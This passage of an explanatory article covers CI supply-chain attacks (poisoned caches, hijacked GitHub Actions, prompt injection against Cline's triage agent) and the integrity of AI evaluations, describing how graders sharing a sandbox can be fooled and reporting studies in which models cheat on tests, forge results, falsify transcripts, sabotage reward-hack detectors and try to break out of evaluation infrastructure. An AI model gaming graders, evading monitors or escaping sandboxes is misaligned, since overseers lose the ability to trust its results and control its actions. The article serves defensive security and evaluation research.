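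Building code in one workflow and publishing it from another protects the credentials, but it doesn't make a stranger's code safe to distribute. If marimo had split its test releases this way, a malicious change could not have accessed the token, but it could still have ended up in a published package. To prevent that, a maintainer would have to read the change before the second workflow published anything.

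The saved result is also a trust boundary. Suppose the first workflow saves the test coverage percentage and the second posts it as a comment. The second workflow should check that it has received only a number, because if it pastes unchecked text into a command, part of that text may run as a command.

A mistake of this sort let an attacker compromise the Python package elementary-data in April 2026. Fiedler and Larson report that one of the project's workflows put the text of comments directly into a script. The attacker wrote a comment that ran as code with access to a token that could change the project, and used the token to add a malicious file and start a release. The project's own release process then published the result to PyPI.

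### What one job leaves for the next

Separating the two jobs doesn't help if the first can leave something behind that affects the second. In January 2024, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan disclosed this problem in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch ran some pull requests on its own machines and reused those machines for later jobs. Code from a pull request could stay on a machine until a job with more access ran there.

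PyTorch required approval only for first-time contributors, so the researchers first got a trivial correction accepted. They eventually gained access to credentials that could have let them tamper with PyTorch's releases. GitHub now tells projects that use their own runners with `pull_request_target` to keep those runners away from internal systems and never reuse them between runs.

Jobs can also affect one another through a cache, which stores files from one run to speed up the next. In December 2024, attackers compromised the workflows of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, and planted files in its build cache. Malicious versions of the library then appeared on PyPI. Fiedler and Larson cite an analysis that traced the attack to a `pull_request_target` workflow. Workflows with this trigger can now read the main branch's cache but can't change it unless a maintainer overrides the restriction.

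AI graders that start from a fresh copy of the project, as Amazon's does, avoid both problems as long as the tested model could not write to the place the copy came from.

### When the checking tool is the way in

Workflows commonly use components, called actions, that other people maintain. An action can access whatever its job can access, so an attacker who takes over a popular action can attack workflows that use it without sending a pull request.

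In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action that lists the files a change affects. FortiGuard Labs' *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* reports that more than 23,000 repositories used it. The altered code copied credentials from the runner into the build logs, according to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025). For public projects, anyone may be able to read those logs.

In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to look for affected runs between March 12 and March 15 and to replace any exposed credentials. It also said that an earlier compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, might have made the attack possible. That earlier compromise lasted less than two hours on March 11. The figure of 23,000 is the number of repositories that used tj-actions. The number that lost credentials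 was probably much smaller, since a repository had to run the action during those few days.

The Trivy attack a year later was more serious. Trivy is a free tool that scans software for security flaws, and many projects run it in CI. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), a report by Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, traces the attack to late February 2026, when attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow and stole a privileged token. Aqua disclosed this on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, which still worked.

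On March 19, the attackers used that remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of its main GitHub action to malicious code. A version tag is a label, such as "0.34", that points to a particular state of the code, and whoever controls the project can move it. Projects that had been using the same tag for months therefore ran the attackers' code without changing anything.

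The malicious code collected credentials and sent them out before the genuine scan ran, so users got normal results from a compromised checker. A sensible-looking verdict is therefore weak evidence that the system producing it is still secure.

Aqua says it identified and contained the attack within about three hours, but according to its list of exposure periods, the main action stayed dangerous for almost 12. On March 22, the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions. Aqua found no sign that they reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems with separate credentials.

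Aqua gives two explanations for the one tag that the attackers didn't move. One is that a GitHub feature for locking releases protected it. The other is that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers had used as the base for their malicious version, so moving it would have caused them problems. If the second explanation is right, the tag's survival isn't evidence that the locking feature works. Aqua recommends that users refer to actions by commit hash instead of by tag. A commit hash is a long identifier computed from the code and its history, so nobody can redirect it to different code.

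Attackers used the stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of two other projects, LiteLLM and Telnyx. *GitHub Actions is a trap* (2026) points out that LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a common way to use different AI models, ran Trivy in the same CI that it used to publish to PyPI. Both projects have since adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI system that issues temporary credentials to an approved workflow, so there is no permanent token to steal. A scanner running inside the approved workflow could still misuse the temporary credential, so it is safer to scan in one job and publish from another.

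In *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, Trent (2026) mentions estimates that the campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials, and reports two arrests in August.

Trivy's developers apparently knew about the original danger. According to a Julia language forum post, *Reviewing GitHub Actions workflows & tokens*, their workflow file had a comment warning people to be careful. Someone later reintroduced the fault by moving a setup step into a separate file that a pull request could replace. A comment like this only helps if the person making a routine change notices it and sees why it applies.

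### Changing the defaults

GitHub had been warning maintainers about pwn requests since 2021. It also helped some of them directly, and by its own account of one research effort, its staff secured more than 75 workflows over a few months. At that rate, securing thousands of repositories would take decades. In 2025 and 2026 the company began changing the default settings, which apply when a maintainer does nothing. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), many of the year's security changes altered defaults instead of adding options.

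The first change, in December 2025, made `pull_request_target` always use the workflow on a project's main branch (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). Before that, a vulnerable workflow on an old branch could still be used after maintainers had fixed the main branch.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) updated its standard action for fetching code so that it blocks attempts to fetch a fork's pull request into the most commonly misused privileged workflows. Maintainers can override this with a setting that has "unsafe" in its name. The protection doesn't cover code fetched in other ways or workflows started by comments, so it would not have stopped an attack on marimo.

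This change also conflicts with the advice that followed the Trivy attack. GitHub planned to add the protection to older versions of its action in July, and projects that use a general version tag would receive it automatically. Projects that identify the action by commit hash would not, because a hash always refers to the same code. Those projects are safer from a hijacked action, but they have to install security improvements themselves.

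The biggest change is to the trigger itself. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the company would start blocking `pull_request_target` in public repositories on December 2, 2026, unless a project's policy explicitly allows it. GitHub had postponed the change by a month and scheduled two short trials in November so that maintainers could see which workflows would fail. Private repositories are unaffected.

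The new default should protect the many projects that use the trigger without needing it. It will do less for projects that test strangers' changes with credentials, because they have the best reason to turn the trigger back on and are the most likely to contain the fault. The default also doesn't block workflows triggered by comments. Fiedler and Larson recommend that organisations turn those off too where they can.

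Stored credentials are another weak point. In its security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledges that credentials are hard to use safely because they are available to a whole repository or organisation. It plans to let projects narrow that access.

### AI agents in the pipeline

Since 2025, projects have also been adding AI agents to CI to sort bug reports or review pull requests. Some of these agents have credentials, as in OpenAI's published example. The rule that makes `pull_request_target` safe is that a privileged job may read a stranger's text as long as it never runs it. Such agents undermine this rule, because prompt injection can make reading untrusted text nearly as dangerous as running untrusted code.

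This happened to Cline, an open-source coding agent, in February 2026. Its developers had set up an AI model to sort new bug reports and allowed it to run commands. Anyone could submit a report, and Khan, one of the researchers behind the PyTorch disclosure, showed that instructions in a report could take control of the model. The sorting job had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with the job that did. Cline removed the AI workflow and tried to replace the project's credentials, but an old one that could publish to npm still worked, and someone used it to release an unauthorised version. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* lists the Cline and Trivy post-mortems for readers to learn from.

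Other projects have made the same mistakes as Cline. Cline's untrusted job could affect a privileged one through a cache, as at Ultralytics, and the company missed a credential when it replaced the others, as Aqua did a month later. The AI model made the first step of the attack easier, since the attacker could write a request in English.

Splitting the workflow should help here too. The model can read the bug report in a job with no write access and return a label from a fixed list, and a second job can check that the label is on the list before applying it. If a stranger fools the model, the worst result is a wrong label. Free text is harder to check, so an agent that writes comments or code still needs its output reviewed.

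Agents also submit changes and start CI runs. New rules from GitHub (2026) let a project separate permission to contribute code from permission to run workflows, and the project can apply them to GitHub's AI agent, Copilot. An agent could then propose changes, but CI would run them only after a person started the workflow. Waiting for a person loses much of the speed that makes such agents useful, so projects will probably require it only for workflows with valuable credentials.

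### How far does the comparison go?

CI services and AI evaluators both run large amounts of unvetted code, and some of their failures are nearly identical. The security vendor whose scanner lost its credentials to Claude Mythos 5 had run untrusted code where it could reach something valuable. So had CodeRabbit, whose reviewer exposed its keys, and Ultralytics. CI's main lesson, to keep credentials out of any job that untrusted code can influence, should therefore apply directly to AI oversight.

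CI's experience with attackers is harder to apply to AI systems, partly because of the number of attempts. A stranger can open many pull requests, but each is visible under an account that the maintainers can block. A model in training may make millions of attempts, and people read very few of them. Suppose a sandbox has a hole that one attempt in a million would hit by chance. Over three million independent attempts, about the number of sandboxes that Amazon's service created in two weeks, the chance of hitting it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%.

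The model is then trained on the result, so if it stumbles on a hole and gets a higher score, training makes it more likely to use the hole again, even if nobody intended an attack. OpenAI, for example, rewarded an agent for taking full rights on its machine to change a post's time. In CI, rejecting a malicious pull request doesn't make the next contributor any more or less likely to send one. A developer who finds such a hole in training therefore has to fix it and also find out which rewards it affected, which CI has never required.

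Contributors to a public project normally see the test results, often with a full log, so that they can fix their changes. An attacker can use the same log to learn about the runner. Evaluators can hide scores from a tested model, but this has limits. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to satisfy a judge they had only read about. In training, a score can shape a model's behaviour even if the model never sees it.

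AI developers have some advantages over the maintainers of public projects. They choose which tasks to run and can give every attempt an identical sandbox with no credentials in it. They can also stop all their runs at once without turning away volunteers, many of whom have good reasons to want more access.

CI experience is least useful for judging whether test results are correct. A maintainer usually reads a change before merging it, so a stranger gains little by faking a passing test, and most known attacks have tried to steal credentials. In AI training, the test result normally determines the reward without anyone reading the code, so there is more to gain from faking it.

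## Can a score be trusted when tested code runs beside the grader?

Code can fake a passing test without escaping its sandbox or contacting anyone. It only has to change something the grader relies on, and many systems keep the tests, their settings and the results in the same container as the code. The only damage is a wrong verdict, and a firewall can't detect the tampering because it happens entirely inside the sandbox.

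### What the code and the grader share

In the simplest case, the tested code and the grader share a folder. If the code can write to the folder that holds the tests and their settings, it can change the tests, which of them run, or what counts as a failure.

Some graders also load the submitted code into their own process. This is quick and easy to program, because the grader can call the submitted function directly and compare its answer with the correct one. But code in the same process shares the grader's memory. In a language like Python, it can often find the expected answers there, or replace parts of the grader while the grader is running.

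Tested code may be able to fake its results even if it runs in a separate process and can't change the test files. The results still have to reach the system that records the score, perhaps as printed text or a results file. If the tested code can write to the same output or file, the grader can't distinguish a genuine report of a passed test from a fake one.

### The trust fault in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the collection of real GitHub bugs, had this last problem. Its evaluator applies the model's patch inside a container, runs the project's tests there, and reads the results. The designers expected that patches might alter the tests, so the evaluator restores the official test files before running them.

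However, it restores only the files on a fixed list. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that any other file the patch adds stays in place, including files that can change how the testing software reports its results. They demonstrated this with a very short file that made almost every task count as solved without fixing any bugs.

The evaluator accepted test results from inside the container as its own, although the submission could influence anything there once the patch was applied. It should have treated those results as untrusted data. Restoring the original tests undoes any changes the submission made to them, but the submission can still alter the reported results. Amazon's training service leaves test-configuration files out of the patch, which closes the known route. But a list of forbidden files, like a list of restored ones, covers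 only the files its author thought of.

Solution leakage has inflated SWE-bench scores too. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 announced a score of 81.4%, but according to Wang and colleagues, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's history. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built an auditing tool called BenchJack to find out how common such faults are, and published the results in May 2026. They first reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. The last column below shows the number of audited benchmarks in which each class was a major flaw. Four benchmarks had two major flaws and appear twice.

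| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment or a process | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs or interprets data that the agent controls | 2 |
| Prompt injection of a judge | Text in the submission sways a language model that acts as grader | 0 |
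| Weak string matching | The grader looks for words that can appear without a solution | 1 |
| Gaps in scoring logic | Something easier than the intended task earns full marks | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator accepts results that the agent could influence | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it doesn't need, such as root rights | 0 |

BenchJack is a coding agent that first studies a benchmark's scoring system and marks the places where the evaluator handles material from the agent being tested. It then searches for the eight kinds of flaw and tries to build an attack that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The attack must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test. The team had BenchJack target the score because anyone can check whether an attack raised it, while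 a claimed flaw is hard to verify.

The attacks reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the attack fully worked for only some of its several unrelated kinds of task. In eight of the ten, the major flaws included an environment shared by the agent and the evaluator, an evaluator that trusted the agent's output, or one that ran the agent's data as code. In the other two, MLE-Bench and WebArena, the agent could access the answers and the scoring was weak.

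BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. This count is less certain than the attack results, because a successful attack confirms only the flaws it uses, and some of the others may be harmless on their own. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The single-task flaws hardly changed the total score, but one flaw affecting every task could make the score meaningless.

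### Repairs that held and repairs that didn't

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, which stopped almost all of the original attacks. But BenchJack found new attacks on the repaired versions, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version that developers cite most often, were still highly vulnerable.

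The team continued with four of the benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of tasks in each were hackable, and BenchJack found no more attacks on WebArena or OSWorld. These results are encouraging, but the team had selected these four because the first repair worked best on them. A stronger model might also find attacks that BenchJack missed.

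The explanation offered for the difference is that the four already had good features, such as stronger isolation and strictly formatted results. When the agent and the evaluator share a process, each repair blocks one route of attack but leaves the process shared. SWE-bench Pro doesn't fit this division neatly, since it improved greatly even though its major flaws included both isolation failure and trusted output. But SWE-bench Verified shows that a repair can look complete against the attack that prompted it and still fail against the next one.

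### What models have done without being told to

BenchJack was designed to cheat, so its success isn't evidence that any model got its published score by cheating. Evaluators have looked for such evidence in the records of ordinary tests, where nobody had asked the model to cheat.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched for cheating. CAISI counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how the evaluator set it up. The model's intentions don't matter under this definition because, as NIST's *Background* explains, an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

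Models cheated successfully in 0.3% of CAISI's records for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, by looking up answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, they found newer versions of the code in 0.1% of records and disabled checks to make tests pass in another 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal benchmark where models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server but crashed it instead.

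These are lower bounds. CAISI had several language models review each record and counted only cases where the models' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10 (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025).

*Every Model Cheats* (2026), a later study by Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode, found much more cheating. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and had every record audited individually. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, including failures, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Since the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, the equivalent figure is about 15% of all runs, some 50 times CAISI's. The newer models, different tasks and closer auditing could each account for part of the gap.

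The strictest anti-cheating instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the models searched the web less and probed the test infrastructure more, so the instructions may have moved some of the remaining cheating closer to the grader.

In both studies, many of the cheats involved looking up an answer. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives a better idea of how often models tamper with tests that are within easy reach. It gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems, with the test files in a folder that the agents could edit. On the 145 sound problems, three commercial agents changed the tests and then passed them in only one of 435 runs, and wrote expected answers directly into their programs in four.

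The other nine problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers, and some were nearly impossible to pass honestly. On these nine, the agents wrote in the expected answers in nine of 27 runs, though they never edited the tests first. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, and the models date from 2025. Still, the contrast is consistent with the incidents in which agents attacked outside systems after their own tasks had become impossible.

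AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar case. A hacking task was misconfigured and no model could have solved it. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off an alert and failed, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations. The Decoder gives the rates, including failed attempts, as 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with three other models in between. AISI reviews records by hand and knows of no successful cheat in its published results. It couldn't rely on the models to help identify cheating, since they often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning and, when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time.

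### When cheating makes a score unusable

Even a moderate amount of cheating can make a score impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

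eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Neither rule is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure could underestimate its ability. Counting cheats as successes credits it with work it never did. METR didn't consider any of the estimates reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, which adds that the model had exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks.

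Newer models from the same company cheat much less on at least one test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. For other companies' models, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives figures of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

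The differences within one company are nearly as large. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. AISI likewise found no clear link between a model's general ability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. If so, more capable models won't necessarily cheat at high rates.

Gray Swan's figures cover more than grader tampering. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the 25 scenarios also include agents that defeat the purpose of a task or cross a boundary. In one, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which doesn't show that the agent would forge a test result. The lowest rates may also be partly due to models recognising a test and behaving better in it.

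### Why a false pass is worse in training

Someone who finds a cheat in an evaluation can correct the score, but by the time they find one in training, the reward for the false pass has already changed the model, and the effect can grow quickly.

Suppose that honest attempts at a set of hard tasks succeed 20% of the time, that cheating always works, and that the model cheats in 1% of attempts. A simple form of training keeps the successful attempts and teaches the model to imitate them. Among those successes, the share of cheats is

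0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 4.8%.

If the model then cheats at that rate, the next three rounds of training raise the rate to about 20%, 56% and 86%. Cheating succeeds five times as often as honest attempts do, so each round multiplies the ratio of cheating to honest attempts by five.

These numbers are only an illustration, because real training usually changes a model more gradually and honest attempts should improve too. But they show that cheating spreads faster when tasks are harder. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, four rounds would raise the cheating rate only from 1% to about 1.5%. If the task were impossible, every rewarded attempt would be a cheat, so even a small share of impossible tasks is dangerous in training.

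OpenAI found an example while investigating the training behind the July 2026 incident. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could check its work by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the hidden copy was stored. It got access to the original and submitted an exact copy. It received a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

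The comparison service was useful only because it connected the agent to the hidden library, but the same connection also gave the agent a way to access the library itself. OpenAI has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it found that this general kind of cheating increased over the training runs. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's history, as in many of the evaluation records. OpenAI also notes that users sometimes want shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

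### Learning more than how to cheat

A model that learns to fool a grader may also learn to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The team took a model that had been through only its initial training on text and gave it documents describing ways to make programming tests pass without solving the task. Several of these methods work because the code runs in the same process as its tests. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real Anthropic coding tasks that the team knew were vulnerable.

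The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its results worsened on tests unrelated to programming. Nobody had trained it to deceive or sabotage, but when asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its answers, planning to appear well-behaved while hiding harmful aims. In another test, the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

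After ordinary safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Changing the instructions during training worked much better. When they described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the harm came largely from how the model interpreted the cheating in context. A model that cheats against its instructions may be learning to disregard instructions in general.

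The study shows that the effect can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and picked vulnerable tasks. The conditions weren't entirely artificial, though, since the tasks came from Anthropic's own training. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that also found that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

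Cheating can spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did.

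Even after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated, so a grader that catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may still help it spread. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Some agents may have taken the statement about visible tests as permission, which would raise all the rates but wouldn't explain the differences between the groups.

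### Agents that tried to mislead the grader

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is the clearest case of models trying to corrupt a verdict. According to OpenAI, the agents tried to put malicious code into the evaluator's container, print text designed to mislead whatever read it, and alter their own records to satisfy a judge that didn't exist.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the agents' records of their actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is reassuring, but OpenAI can only count the attempts it noticed, and a successful alteration would be harder to notice than a failed one. The agents were targeting the automated grader, and OpenAI found little sign that they were also trying to fool human reviewers.

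METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. The logs may have been intact, but some of what they recorded may have been misleading. A grader that reads such a log has the same problem as SWE-bench's evaluator. Protecting the log from later changes doesn't make its contents true if the tested model controlled what went into it.

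## Which protections reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

A grader that accepts forged results needs a different fix from a sandbox with an open connection. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly warned that treating the incidents of summer 2026 as one event would lead to the wrong remedy. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped AISI, which had deliberately switched on internet access. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but its agents got out through a package service. A run passes through several protections in turn, and each one stops some of these failures and misses others.

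### Screening the code first

A checker can read a patch before running it, then refuse it or send it to a stronger sandbox if something looks wrong. This can catch known malware, unexpected new dependencies and changes to build files, all of which could run code before the first test. It will miss well-disguised harmful code and anything the program downloads later.

Screening takes a little time for each patch and rejects some harmless ones. The screening tool can also be attacked, as CodeRabbit learned, so it should have no credentials and should not load settings from the patch. An agent produces its commands during the run, so an evaluator has to screen them one at a time.

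### A fresh virtual machine for each run

A disposable virtual machine serves one run and is then gone, so files that the code leaves behind can't affect the next run.

The delay this adds depends on how the machine starts. *Nanvix* (2026), which proposes a new operating system for short cloud jobs, compared several kinds of sandbox running the same tiny web service. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are programs that run lightweight virtual machines, or microVMs. A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine that has already started.

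| Sandbox | Median start time | Median reply time | Requests a second, each in a new sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | – | 0.12 ms | 4,310 |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms | 9 |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms | 43 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 1,048 ms | 0.20 ms | 43 |
| Firecracker from a snapshot | 69 ms | – | 43 |

gVisor started much sooner than a microVM booting from scratch, but it replied more slowly and coped worse with a burst of new requests. Snapshots removed most of the microVM's delay.

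Reported startup times for ordinary containers depend on what the researchers timed. In *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), the low-level program that launches containers took 59 ms on a busy machine. In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) measured a Docker start at 1,157 ms on a hard disk and about half that on solid-state storage.

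Fetching files often takes far longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container took 17.4 seconds to get ready when its image, the saved files it starts from, was not already on the machine. Downloading and unpacking one part of the image took 15 of those seconds. Restoring a snapshot with a software package already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that preparing a whole software project took an average of 89 seconds with containers and 24 seconds with the lighter sandbox it proposes.

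A one-second start takes 20 times as long as a 50-millisecond calculation, the kind of job that *Sandlock* (2026) uses to argue for lighter sandboxes. The same delay hardly matters for an agent. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of all microVMs at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek last longer than 15.5 minutes, and a one-second start adds about 0.1% to a run of that length.

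The bigger drawback is that fewer virtual machines than containers fit on a server. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server without trouble. At those densities, one of its clusters, which runs 380,000 sandboxes at peak times, would need about 119 servers for containers or 475 for microVMs. DeepSeek therefore uses containers for most software tasks and recommends microVMs for security work. It runs the containers inside larger virtual machines, which helps protect the physical server, but a kernel flaw could still expose containers on the same virtual machine to one another.

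gVisor's main drawback is compatibility. The lab behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) began with gVisor alone, then moved a growing share of its tasks to microVMs because of missing Linux features and subtle bugs. gVisor also slows some operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an extra 2 to 5 ms for each new network connection and 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. An agent that waits 0.5 to 3 seconds for each reply from its model would lose little, but a large build that reads thousands of files could slow down noticeably.

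Virtual machines can fail too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that was told to escape and got out of an ordinary virtual machine three times, but not out of Firecracker.

A fresh sandbox also inherits anything left in the image it starts from. DeepSeek has agents build the environments in which other agents train, so it gives the builders separate accounts and removes leftover files that might contain answers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session, with a pool of them started in advance to avoid the wait. Idle containers use only about 50 MB of memory each, as measured in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026).

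### Keeping credentials outside

If a task requires access to a protected service, a separate program can hold the key outside the sandbox and add it to requests that the rules allow, so the code in the sandbox has no key to steal. *Tracekit Box* (2026) presents a sandbox with this feature and reports that no similar product was known to offer it as standard.

In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put the rules, credentials and logs in a second virtual machine, which handles every file and network request from the agent's machine. An agent that takes over its entire virtual machine, as two of OpenAI's did in July, still can't read the credentials or edit the logs. On a development board, the design slowed file access and short messages by less than 15% but cut network bandwidth by half or more. They expect the lost bandwidth to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The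 design relies on changes to the processor's firmware, so most evaluators could not adopt it soon.

Neither arrangement prevents an agent from misusing a request that the rules allow. If the outside program will post comments for the agent, the agent can post harmful ones without seeing the key, so each key still needs narrow permissions.

### Closing the network, and the services behind it

Denying outbound access by default prevents most side effects and stops stolen data from leaving. The evaluator then allows only the connections a task needs. DeepSeek sets these rules for each sandbox and can change them between stages of a task. For example, a sandbox can be allowed to reach the Python package registry but not npm.

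Blocking connections can also break honest work, as it did for some of Amazon's known-good patches.

Every permitted connection is still a possible way out. DeepSeek's agents used package services to look for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write. OpenAI's agents used package services to post messages and reach the internet.

A safer package service would hold a fixed set of packages, let sandboxes read but not write, and have no internet connection while untrusted code was running. Someone would have to keep the packages up to date, and an agent that needed an unusual one would have to wait for approval or do without it. DeepSeek keeps the servers that run its training code on a separate network from the sandboxes, with a single gateway between them. This leaves much less for an attacker to reach, but the gateway has to be very secure.

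### Limits on everything a run can fill

Limits on time, memory, processes and disk space keep one output from using up the resources that others need. These limits should also cover the records the checker keeps. One agent at DeepSeek ran a command that prints text endlessly, and the platform used up tens of gigabytes saving all of it for users to read later.

Some crashes happen even when a run stays well within its quotas. Another DeepSeek agent was searching the files on its machine when it triggered a bug in the kernel and crashed it. Giving each run its own virtual machine would confine such a crash to that run. Strict limits also reduce accuracy, as Anthropic found when it tightened a benchmark's memory limits.

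### A grader the code can't reach

Even in a fresh grading sandbox, the tests still have to call the patched code, so the two end up side by side again.

Keeping the expected answers outside the sandbox is safer. The grader sends an input into the sandbox, receives an output, and compares it with the correct answer somewhere the code can't reach. The grader treats the output only as data, so a forged message that all the tests passed counts as a wrong answer. This method requires a second sandbox and often a rewrite of the tests, since many projects test internal functions that can't easily be called from outside. It also doesn't protect against weak tests or leaked solutions.

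DeepSeek's experience shows why separation is better than protecting files inside a shared sandbox. Its agents searched the platform's logs for answers and tried to forge user requests and replace the program that ran their commands. DeepSeek added access rules that apply even to the root account. One agent then tried to get around them and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these rules address only part of the problem.

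### Watching runs and stopping them

Live monitoring is meant to catch failures that the other protections miss. Its main drawback is false alarms. One DeepSeek cluster runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. If a monitor raised a false alarm in 0.1% of them, staff would have to handle about 3,000 a day, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

OpenAI has changed how it responds to alerts like the one in June, when staff were unsure and let the run continue. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

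Half an hour is probably fast enough for a long attack like the one on Hugging Face, but too slow for a single harmful action, such as publishing a malicious package.

Anthropic's newer monitor acts before harm occurs. According to Anthropic, when the monitor detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Using such a monitor in training is harder because a model could learn to avoid detection instead of to behave. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion.

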